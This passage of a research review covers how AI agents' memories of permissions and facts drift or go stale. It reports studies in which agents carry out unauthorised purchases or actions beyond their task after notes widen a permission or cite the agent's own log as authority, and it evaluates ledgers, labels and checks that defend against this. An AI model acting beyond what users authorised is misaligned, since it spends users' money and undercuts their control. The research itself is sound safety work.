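Even a correctly recorded permission can change as a model rewrites its notes. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep notes on who could do what in a company and another model act on those notes. In one scenario, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and a later message limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model adds refreshments to the buyer's permission, and the second model orders them.

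When the first model wrote structured notes once from the full history, the second model carried out 0.8% of the requests it should have refused. When the first model updated its notes piece by piece without rereading the earlier history, the second carried out 27.7%. Rebuilding the notes from the full history at regular intervals reduced this to 4.3%. When the notes wrongly granted permission, the second model acted on it 99% of the time. After the researchers corrected those notes, it carried out the request in 1 of 390 trials.

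The note-writing models also treated the agent's own activity log as a source of permission. They created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 when the log entries had no relevant content. If Ana's assistant books one refundable room and logs it, the log entry could later look like evidence that Ana has a policy of booking refundable rooms.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls the gradual widening of a permission "privilege drift". Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority.

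### Keeping a ledger of agreements

Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Grounding Layer, works alongside an existing memory system and requires no training. After each session, a model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each entry records the arrangement's proposer, content, status and scope, along with any earlier version and the dialogue that supports it. The refundable-room policy would have "assistant" as its proposer and "pending" as its status.

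Before the assistant takes an action with outside effects, its model finds the relevant ledger entry, and fixed rules determine what happens next. The assistant may carry out a confirmed arrangement within its scope, must ask about a pending or rejected one, and must follow the latest version of a revised one. If the rules allow the action, the system also searches the original dialogue for anything the ledger missed. If the ledger check fails to run, the action goes ahead anyway, which seems a poor default for payments.

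These results are from new runs. Some tests included a proposal that was ignored or a request outside an agreed limit. Unauthorised execution is the share of those tests in which the assistant carried out the proposal.

| Model and memory | Sensitivity, before and after | Unauthorised execution, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, full history | 6% → 56% | 51% → 13% |
| DeepSeek, LangMem | 17% → 36% | 30% → 9% |
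| Qwen, full history | 13% → 49% | 53% → 12% |
| Qwen, LangMem | 21% → 51% | 44% → 8% |

Sensitivity rose in all ten tested combinations of model and memory. Part of the gain came from the checks rather than the ledger. With MemOS, DeepSeek reached a sensitivity of 27% and Qwen 36% when they had the same checks and access to the dialogue but no ledger. Adding the ledger raised these to 44% and 41%, but only DeepSeek's improvement was statistically significant. The rules also match the benchmark's own definition of a correct action, so some improvement was to be expected. The assistant still got about half or more of the pairs wrong.

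All the models in these experiments were small or fast versions. Zhan and colleagues tested larger ones and found that size didn't help when a note had lost its source. Given such notes, GPT-5.5 took the unauthorised action in 54.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 56.3%. Explicitly labelling each note with what it could authorise cut this to 1.4% for GPT-5.5, but only to 33.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Mentioning the source in the note's wording helped much less, lowering the average rate across seven models from 50.3% to 40.5%.

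In a complete system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, automatic labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% of tests to none, without reducing the number of legitimate tasks completed. But in the authorised conversations, users always stated the whole fact or rule themselves. A label based on who worded a rule would probably mark the refundable-room policy as unauthorised even if Ana had replied "Yes, always do that". Cerruti and colleagues found that strict filtering by source reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but also reduced legitimate ones from 93.1% to 53.2%.

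### Whether moving on means no

When a user ignores a proposal, the benchmark requires the assistant to ask rather than treat the proposal as rejected. This fits Traum's view that an unrelated reply acknowledges nothing. Real replies are often less clear. In a sample of WildChat conversations, Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of them and ignored 24.3%. In 41.3% of cases, they carried on with the proposed activity without saying they agreed.

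A reply that carries on with the task without explicitly accepting a proposal may authorise the next step but not a standing policy. If Ana had answered the refundable-room proposal with "Book the one near the river", the assistant could reasonably have chosen the refundable rate for that room, but not for every later one. The researchers took 40 scenarios in which the user had accepted a proposal, replaced the acceptance with this kind of reply, and tested DeepSeek on them. It carried out the standing proposal 31% of the time, the same rate as when the user had ignored it, compared with 43% after explicit acceptance. DeepSeek therefore seems to respond to clear agreement but not to distinguish between a user who carries on and one who changes the subject.

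### Whether the assistant should always ask

The benchmark partly allows for proposals too trivial to ask about, because its paired scores use only scenarios in which the right action differs between the two versions. People who judged the scenarios agreed with the official answers 88% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether the assistant could act if it disclosed its assumption. Counting such disclosed actions as correct raised the sensitivity of Hermes with Qwen from 21% to 37%, but made little or no difference to the other three combinations of agent and model.

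People may be more permissive than the benchmark *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026). Three computer science students judged proposed actions that went beyond the user's request, such as moving a meeting when the user had only asked for a calendar review. In 8 of 12 cases, most of the students said the assistant should act. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were far stricter when they judged the same actions. But every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out tasks itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of judgments and 4.2% of tasks.

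Which actions people want to confirm seems to depend on more than the stakes. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, suggests that they wanted confirmation mainly when an action was irreversible or visible to others, although it couldn't separate the two factors. By that standard, the assistant could book one refundable room and tell Ana, since she can cancel it, but it would still need her answer on the standing policy.

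An assistant could also learn when a particular user wants it to ask. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested this with four simulated users over 99 sessions each. Memory systems that retrieved selected notes did no better than no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but the assistant then applied work preferences to personal matters and personal preferences to work.

Asking the user for permission protects her only if she considers the question before answering. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, this group approved 66.8% of them. People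 who had set no rules and had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions beyond the task. The groups didn't see exactly the same requests, so the rules may not have caused the difference, but an "ask" rule didn't stop most of these actions.

If Ana approves the refundable-room policy without much thought, she will need a way to withdraw her approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It found that most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke permissions they had given, but few of the research systems did.

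## How remembered facts go out of date and how systems retire them

Users normally say so when they revoke a permission, but when their circumstances change, they may mention only a consequence of the change. Suppose an assistant has saved the notes "Ana lives in Lisbon" and "Ana can visit Lisbon venues after work". Ana then asks which broadband company to use for her new flat in Porto. Both notes are now probably stale memories, meaning they were true when saved but no longer are, though she mentions neither.

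Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. A later remark m makes an earlier belief v false, given ordinary knowledge of the world K:

m and K together imply ¬v

The second condition is that nobody has explicitly denied or corrected v. "I no longer live in Lisbon" would therefore not count.

Implicit conflicts come in two kinds. In a same-attribute conflict, both remarks concern the same thing, as with Ana's home in Lisbon and her new flat in Porto. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another. Ana's move makes it hard for her to visit Lisbon venues after work, though she said nothing about venues. The researchers give the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg.

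### Recognising, resisting and acting

STALE contains 400 scenarios, half of each kind. Language models wrote the old and new remarks, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. The two remarks appear in separate sessions within a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens. Three questions follow each history, for a total of 1,200.

| What the question tests | How it might look for Ana |
|---|---|
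| Recognising the change | "Does Ana still live in Lisbon?" |
| Resisting an outdated premise | "Since Ana lives in Lisbon, which evening classes near her home would suit her?" |
| Acting on the change | "Where could I meet a supplier near home on Tuesday?" |

In each cell below, the first figure is for same-attribute conflicts and the second is for propagated ones. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own.

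| System | Recognising | Resisting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 4% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| LightMem | 53% / 22% | 1% / 1% | 24% / 8% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing systems. When asked directly, it nearly always recognized that a same-attribute fact had changed, but when a question assumed the old fact was still true, it avoided going along with that assumption only 30% of the time. An assistant could correctly answer "Do you know where Ana lives now?" and still recommend classes in Lisbon, where she used to live.

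A model judge marked the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 answers. In all seven disagreements on the acting questions, the judge rejected an answer that the humans had accepted, so the scores for acting may be slightly too low.

### Retrieving a new fact without retiring the old one

LightMem retrieved the new evidence it needed for 77.5% of the recognition and resistance questions. When it had that evidence, it still failed 56% of the recognition questions and 99% of the resistance questions.

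The problem started when LightMem stored the new remark. The three existing entries it retrieved for comparison included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. The old and new facts then both stayed in the store, and the wording of a question could determine which one LightMem retrieved first. In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem correctly answered that the user had moved, but when asked about Seattle resources, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave advice for Seattle.

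Models that read the whole history may have a similar problem. In two Qwen models, Chao and colleagues found clear attention from the question to both remarks but little from the newer session to the older one. This is consistent with the models leaving the conflict unresolved until somebody asks, although attention patterns can't establish this.

### How CUPMEM retires a memory

CUPMEM tries to settle conflicts when new evidence arrives. It sorts memories into ten areas of life, such as health or work, each divided into slots. Some slots hold one value, such as where the user lives, and others hold several, such as preferences. With Ana's message about broadband, it would work like this:

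1. **Extract the change.** A model picks out whatever bears on her present situation and proposes an entry, "Ana lives in Porto", for the location slot.
2. **Update that slot.** The system can add the entry, refine or replace the existing one, or do nothing.
3. **Search for dependent facts.** It looks through the areas that the message touches and those that common sense suggests a move would affect, such as her routine. It also checks a limited number of entries from everywhere else, in case the first two searches missed something.
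4. **Judge each old entry.** A model decides whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. "Unknown" would suit the note about visiting venues if Ana might still travel to Lisbon every week.
5. **Restrict what later answers can use.** When a question arrives, the system works out what it presupposes and checks that against the labels. Only active entries count as present facts. Stale ones remain available as history.

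The third step resembles the way a truth maintenance system follows justifications, except that nobody recorded the links between facts beforehand, so a model has to guess them from common sense.

CUPMEM raised the overall score of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes mainly from resisting outdated premises, and it did much worse at acting, scoring 32% to Gemini's 43%. One likely reason is that the fifth step works best when a question contains a premise to block. "Where could I meet a supplier near home?" doesn't mention Lisbon, so the system has to infer that Ana's address matters.

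The weak model probably contributed too. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMEM with a much larger Qwen model on 60 of the propagated conflicts. It scored 75% on acting and used about 2 million tokens per scenario. Their own method, also called TRACE, checks saved notes when an agent returns to a task that others have continued. It scored 60% with a quarter as many tokens. TRACE brought no consistent benefit on another test, where users had explicitly replaced the old facts, so such a check may be worth running only when changes are implicit.

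### Arguable inferences

Some of STALE's conflicts depend on debatable inferences. In one, a user who has got used to living in Portland later reports that a scorpion had crept into a boot to escape the dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has moved away, but they could also be on holiday or staying with a relative.

Suppose the assistant gives a 5% chance, before the remark, that the user has moved to the desert and a 10% chance that they are only visiting. If residents are twice as likely as visitors to make such a remark, and nobody elsewhere would make it, the remark makes the two explanations equally likely. The assistant should then ask, or at least avoid relying on either city. Under the marking rules, a reply that treats Portland as doubtful would pass the recognition question, but a cautious reply to the acting question could fail for being too vague.

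The reviewers removed scenarios that relied only on "loose logical association", and many of the rest are more convincing. In one, a user who used to seal windows against coastal damp later describes sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering system for agave plants. Visitors rarely do these chores, so the user has probably moved.

The resistance questions also differ from ordinary conversation because an evaluator asks them about the user. If Ana herself wrote, "Find me an evening class near my flat in Lisbon," her message would be new evidence that she still has a flat there. The assistant should mention Porto and ask which she means instead of correcting her, since she knows better than it does where she lives.

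Another limitation of STALE is that every question concerns a fact that has changed. The test therefore doesn't penalize a system that treats all its old notes as unreliable, even though such a system would keep asking Ana whether she still speaks Portuguese.

### Following the consequences of a change

When one remembered fact changes, how many others a system should revise depends on what caused the change. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) contrasts a single fact that changes alone with a relocation, which changes several related facts together. Ignoring the whole memory store after an isolated change would discard good notes, while correcting only the city after a relocation would leave other errors in place.

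Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use recorded links to decide. Their system stores memories as a graph whose links show which memory supports another and which decision used it. Each memory has one of four labels. Suppose Ana's workshop has just moved online:

| Label | Meaning | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The system can rely on it | "The speaker is free on 12 May" |
| Needs verification | Something that supported it has changed | "Everyone needs lunch" |
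| Historical only | It records a decision based on such a memory | "Order from the caterer by the river" |
| Superseded | New evidence has replaced it | "The workshop is in person" |

A model first compares new evidence with existing memories and identifies those the evidence directly replaces. A program then follows links from the replaced memories and relabels the memories that depend on them. The labels affect how highly each memory ranks in a search, but the system deletes nothing. A memory about a similar subject stays active if no link connects it to the change.

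The test had 100 cases, with one question each about the present, an outdated premise and the past.

| Method | Present | Outdated premise | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 95% | 28% | 100% |
| Rewriting old memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| Search that follows links between notes | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% |

PACMI's overall accuracy was 99%, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of the benefit came from a separate check for outdated premises when a question arrived, and accuracy fell to 83% without it. When PACMI did not relabel dependent memories, it made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

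This test made it easy to do without relabelling, because each case had only six old memories and the answering model could see five entries, so it usually had the new evidence however the memories were labelled. The researchers also supplied the links between memories, which a real assistant would have to work out. No case included a dependent memory that should have stayed active because something else supported it, a situation small models often got wrong after a user withdrew a premise. If PACMI had a link from the free room to 12 May, it would mark the date as needing verification. That is safer than deleting the date, provided the assistant then checks the speaker's diary.

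### Old and new versions side by side

A system may retrieve the old version of a fact even after the new one has been plainly stated. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. The system received the versions of each fact in order, then answered a question about the current one. A question such as "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?" resembles the old statement as closely as the new one. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

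Putting the newest version of a fact first can still fail when a model reads the results and answers. Murshed compared two systems that returned the same first result for every question. One kept all the versions, so older ones could appear further down, while the other had overwritten the older ones.

| What the system returned | Right first result | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
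|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, by similarity | 46% | 56% | 96% | 61% | 96% |
| All versions, newest first | 99% | 33% | 98% | 68% | 96% |
| Latest version only | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

Without dates, leaving the old versions in view lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5. Qwen tended to use whichever statement came last, so putting the current fact first made it less likely to use that fact. Showing the year beside each statement removed nearly all of the loss. So if the assistant retrieves both of Ana's addresses, it also needs to see when she gave each one.

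Existing memory systems failed at different steps. The older release of Mem0 that Murshed tested compared each new statement with stored ones and could update them. The newer release only added statements, so it kept both of Sagan's teams and ranked the old one first. Graphiti marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. Ranking the valid facts first raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 89%.

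The choice of model to extract facts for the store also made a large difference. The table shows how often the older Mem0 release put the current fact first in a smaller test of 150 facts.

| Instruction for extracting facts | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's default, facts about the user | 57% | 6% |
| Facts about any named person or thing | 59% | 79% |

GLM-4.6 followed the default instruction literally and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements, because they concerned athletes and politicians. Qwen followed it less strictly and stored them anyway. GLM-4.6 would presumably have stored Ana's own address, but it might have ignored a change in the caterer's prices. In another system, LangMem, GLM-4.6 added facts from its training, including a team that none of the statements had mentioned.

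Two statements about the same thing are harder to match when their wording differs. One common method treats statements as versions of the same fact if they are similar enough. Its share of correct first results fell from 86% to 51% when later statements used short forms of names. For example, Ana might write "the river place" one week and the restaurant's full name the next, and an assistant could easily store them as two venues.

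### Checking the draft answer

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, check the answer before the user sees it and don't change the memory store. The usual check, which lists a draft's claims and compares them with the evidence, misses a stale assumption that the draft depends on but doesn't state. For example, if the station is in Lisbon, "Try the café by the station" depends on Ana living there but doesn't say so. When it checked drafts by listing claims, GPT-5.5 found the outdated premise in 88% of drafts answering recognition questions but only 38% of those answering acting questions.

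Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the other direction, listing what has changed about the user and checking whether the draft fits each current value. A model then proposes specific changes, such as Lisbon to Porto, and supplies a quotation for the old value and one for the new. A program confirms that both quotations come from the stored conversation and that the one for the new value is later. If the draft relies on the old value, the system rewrites it and mentions the correction. If the current value is unclear, the system ends the answer with a question to the user.

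These are the results on STALE with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, averaged over the two kinds of conflict:

| Method | Recognising | Resisting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved notes only | 45% | 17% | 56% | 39.5% |
| Earlier version of the check | 74% | 66% | 66% | 68.6% |
| With quoted and dated changes | 72% | 71% | 78% | 73.6% |

The final version did far better at acting than CUPMEM had in its original test, but even without any check, Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher than CUPMEM on acting. The comparison therefore doesn't show that checking answers is better than updating memory. A variant of StateAuditor reached 87.9%, but it saw all three questions about a scenario at once, which no assistant could do in practice.

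Sun and He also tested cases where nothing had changed. The full system rewrote 80% of those answers, mostly to add a question, and model judges considered more than half of the questions unnecessary. A version that made corrections but asked no questions rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE, which seems a good tradeoff for most users.

The program checks that quotations are real and in the right order, but not whether the later one replaces the earlier one. It rejected all 900 test cases with invented quotations, reversed dates or similar faults, but accepted all 290 in which the later quotation was real and didn't replace the earlier one. For example, it would confirm that Ana mentioned Porto after Lisbon, even if she had only visited Porto for the weekend. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system didn't improve accuracy.

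### Settling a conflict early or late

A system that settles conflicts when it stores new information does the work once, and every later answer can use the result. It also settles them before it sees a question that could bias it towards the old fact. Settling conflicts early matters most when a fact changes repeatedly. Qin and Lu (2026) found in *Memory of Memory* that a system which settled the current value when new information arrived stayed at 100% as revisions accumulated, while one that reconstructed the sequence of revisions for each question fell to 25%.

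But nobody can foresee every consequence of a change. When Ana mentions Porto, the assistant may have hundreds of notes about her, most of which will never matter again. When she later asks it to arrange a venue visit, it knows exactly which note to check. Waiting until then to check also lets it use any evidence that has arrived since she mentioned Porto. The disadvantages are that the assistant has to repeat the work and the user has to wait for it. StateAuditor's extra checks took about five seconds on average.

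The two approaches combine well. The assistant could replace Ana's address as soon as she mentions the new flat, mark related notes for checking, and examine a draft more closely before booking something. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a way to limit the processing this requires, using simple rules for clear replacements and a model only for ambiguous ones.

### Deleting old facts or keeping their history

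Overwriting keeps the store small and prevents old and new facts from appearing together, but it works badly when information arrives out of order. Suppose Ana pastes in the venue's March prices and later adds the February quotation. A system that keeps whatever arrived last will replace the current prices with the old ones. When Murshed delivered the last two versions of a quarter of the facts in reverse order, the accuracy of overwriting fell from 97% to 73%. Replacing a fact only when the new statement had a later date prevented this drop, but that rule failed when the dates were wrong.

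An overwritten fact is also hard to recover. In an example from Qin and Lu, a client's budget rises from 30,000 dollars to 50,000, and a week later the user says the increase was a mistake. To undo the change, the system needs the old figure and a record that 50,000 replaced it. Qin and Lu's system keeps both and restored the earlier value in every test of this kind, while a memory that overwrites old values restored it in none. Their system also labels replaced values differently from values that were wrong all along, which preserves the difference between an update and a revision.

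*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against always letting the newest fact replace older ones, because two facts that seem to conflict may each be true in a different context. For example, Ana might spend weekdays in Porto and weekends in Lisbon.

Keeping a dated history therefore seems the better default, as long as the assistant leaves retired facts out of ordinary answers or shows their dates. The main exception is information the user wants removed. If Ana asks the assistant to forget her old address, it should delete the address, not just mark it "historical only".

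## What the tests measure and what they leave out

Ana's planning includes a proposal she ignored, a price the assistant guessed, a change of format and an old address she may want deleted. Most experiments on shared assumptions test only one or two of these. A model usually plays the user, and another model often grades the replies.

### What benchmarks cover

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, examined what 16 benchmarks score. Two trained coders rated each benchmark on eight properties, from 0 if it ignores the property to 2 if it explicitly measures it. Their ratings agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87. Four of the properties bear on shared assumptions:

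| Property | Explicitly measured | Partly measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of context across turns | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Grounding | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Who does the work of repair | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Helping the user check an answer | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The two benchmarks that explicitly measure grounding are RIFTS and Common Ground, in which partners solve a puzzle together. RIFTS scored 0 for context because it grades only the next reply, so Common Ground is the only benchmark with full marks for both grounding and context. Full marks for context don't require a long conversation, since MT-Bench got them with a single predefined follow-up question.

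The sample includes tests such as MMLU-Pro that were not designed to measure conversation, and omits memory tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The audit therefore shows that widely quoted scores measure little about how models handle shared assumptions, but leaves open whether other tests do.

None of the 34 memory and dialogue benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined tests whether an assistant acts only on what the user agreed to in an earlier session, although benchmarks of this kind are more likely than others to include such a test. Twenty test recall of facts or events, 11 test updated facts, and six test grounding within a session. Some benchmarks are counted in more than one of these groups.

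Chen and colleagues had an interest in finding this gap because they built their own benchmark to fill it, but their results suggest that recall tests are a poor substitute. Using the same Qwen model for both tests, the memory system MemOS scored 75% on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts and 11% on telling accepted proposals from ignored ones. The second test is harder because each pair requires two correct actions, but an assistant that got each action right 75% of the time, independently, would still score 56%.

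### Simulated users

Assistant models asked to play a user tend to keep behaving like assistants. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, had a simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. UserLM-8b, a model they trained on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations, stayed in role 94% of the time.

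Two other studies compared simulated users with people on the same kinds of task. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people got help with maths or writing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 shopping and airline tasks.

| | People | GPT-4o as the user |
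|---|---|---|
| Words per message, maths | 15.5 | 87.6 |
| Words per message, writing | 32.6 | 77.5 |
| Short turns, customer service | 29% | 1% |
| Polite turns, customer service | 15% | 49% |

Assistants usually score higher with simulated users than with people. The agent that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers tended to give their details at the start, so the agent had less to work out.

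Naous and colleagues found a similar gap when GPT-4o was the assistant. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They attribute the drop to more realistic users, but UserLM-8b also revealed less of the necessary information, about 76% compared with GPT-4o's 85%, and often added demands of its own. In the customer-service tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, while GPT-4o scored 71. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

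The bias can also run the other way. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks according to how often an agent had completed them with a simulated user. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. The first result is partly a selection effect, since tasks chosen for five failures will tend to go better on another try, but the second is harder to explain that way.

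The agent's success rate also depended on the user. It was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Replacing only the model that simulated the user changed the success rate on the full set of shopping tasks by up to 9 percentage points.

Tests that use a cooperative simulated user probably miss some failures in handling shared assumptions and exaggerate others. The simulated user may answer every proposal, so the assistant never has to interpret silence. If it never objects, like the user in the sharded conversations, mistakes may also last longer.

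Detailed profiles can make simulators more useful. When Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile of each person's habits, the correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. But they drew each profile from that person's own conversation, which a developer testing a new product wouldn't have. The conversations also lasted only one session each, so we can't tell from them whether a simulated user would return three weeks later and only partly remember what it had agreed to.

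### Model judges

Model judges are most reliable on narrow questions. *NC-Bench* (2026) tests whether a reply does the right thing in a conversation, such as repeating something when asked. On a sample of 60 replies, each of two model judges matched a human's pass-or-fail decisions 95% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.90. In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa was 0.68 for judging whether an agent had completed its task and 0.53 for judging the quality of the dialogue.

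High agreement with human raters is also weak evidence that a judge would catch a bad reply, such as the one that treats Ana's silence as consent, if most replies in the test are acceptable. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a judge and human raters gave the same score to 86.7% of one system's dialogue replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.19 because people rated nearly all of the replies highly. Two graders who each pass 93% of replies at random will agree on about 87% of them.

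Human graders often disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five graders gave the same label to only about a quarter of the items, and the model judge did much better on items where people agreed. But in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), GPT-4-turbo was worse than human raters at judging summaries of computer code, even where those raters largely agreed.

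Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If every pair were correlated to that degree, averaging all ten would be worth only

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

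A program that checks the outcome avoids a judge's biases but can still disagree with the user. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either can be wrong, because a user can miss a wrong entry in the database, and the check rejects any result that differs from the expected one, even if it is acceptable.

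### Telling one kind of failure from another

Suppose Ana tells the assistant that her workshop has moved online, but the final budget still includes 600 euros for lunch. The assistant may have lost her message, taken it to mean a hybrid event, or understood it and copied an old table anyway. Scoring only the final budget gives the same result in all three cases, though each needs a different fix.

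Tack and colleagues accepted this limitation so that they could grade the final answer with an existing benchmark's own program. But the score leaves out mistakes that the assistant makes and then repairs before its final answer, and it includes failures unrelated to the user's changes, such as running out of tool calls.

Turn-by-turn probes help to locate the failure. After each change, researchers can ask the assistant what the current plan is. They should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because the question could remind the assistant of something it would otherwise have missed. Three checks then narrow down the cause:

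| Check | If this is the first to fail |
|---|---|
| Is Ana's message, or an accurate note of it, in the text the model received? | The system lost it or didn't retrieve it |
| Does the model describe the current plan correctly when asked? | The model overlooked or misread it |
| Does the next action fit that plan? | The model didn't use what it could report |

The third check is necessary because models that can state a changed fact often go on to act on the old one.

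A model can do well by habit, so paired cases, such as Chen and colleagues' accepted and ignored proposals, are used to show whether the user's earlier reply affected the model's action. If it didn't, probes help explain why.

### What happens in real coding sessions

The largest recent record of real use, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents from more than 700 public projects. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The figure was 50.2% with interruptions included. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

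Not all of this pushback followed a misunderstanding, because the researchers also counted a message as a correction if the user was supplying information missing from their earlier messages. Still, users who push back behave very differently from a simulated user who reveals one detail per turn and never complains.

Goal changes were much less common than corrections. A model sorted each session by the user's main behaviour, and "mind changers" accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal and repeatedly corrected how the agent pursued it. A test with two task changes in seven turns is therefore a stress test rather than a typical conversation. But each session got only one label, so these figures don't count users who changed a single requirement in an otherwise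 stable session.

People also seem to notice wrong assumptions when they see a plan. The step where an agent finishes planning and starts work made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Ana would have a similar chance to stop her assistant if it listed its assumptions before contacting the venue.

These logs have large gaps. The developers chose to share them, and 16% of sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which the user abandoned all the work are often missing. The average success rating was 73.2 out of 100, but it would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. Models assigned the ratings and most of the labels, and Baumann and colleagues advise against taking them at face value.

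The logs also contain little continuous work of the length assumed in tests of long tasks. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

### A test of the whole life of an assumption

A fuller test could follow one user through six sessions over several simulated months. It would contain at least 150,000 tokens and two compactions, and the assistant would have a calendar, a booking system and a memory store. Five events would each come in two versions:

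| Event | Version A | Version B | Right action later, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Ana ignores the proposal to always book refundable rooms | "Yes, always do that" | Ask before applying the policy / book a refundable room |
| Confirming | She lets the assistant pay small deposits for this workshop | She allows it for every workshop | Ask before paying one in the autumn / pay it |
| Changing | She wants a video link because everyone will join online | She wants one for a single absent guest | Cancel lunch / keep it |
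| Withdrawing | She is no longer sure a guest will miss the talk, but the speaker also wants a recording | The guest was the only reason to record | Keep the recording / ask whether to make one |
| Forgetting | She asks the assistant to delete her old address | She says only that she has moved | Have no old address to give / give it as a past address |

Each scenario would run twice. The first run would use a mix of A and B versions of the events, and the second would switch each event to its other version. The assistant would earn credit for an event only if it acted correctly both times. With 200 scenarios, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

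As controls, researchers would run a short version with the same events and no compaction, to measure how much a conversation's length hurts performance. They would also start each event from a transcript in which the assistant had handled the earlier events correctly, so that an early mistake couldn't affect later results. Some scenarios would contain no changes, to identify assistants that question assumptions unnecessarily.

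A script would fix what Ana reveals at the decisive moments. Between those moments, a simulated user could ignore proposals, write short messages and object to mistakes. Real people would repeat about 40 scenarios, some easy and some hard, to check whether the assistants still ranked in the same order. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of smaller check. Ideally, the participants would be planning their own events, since someone playing a part has less reason to care about a lost deposit.

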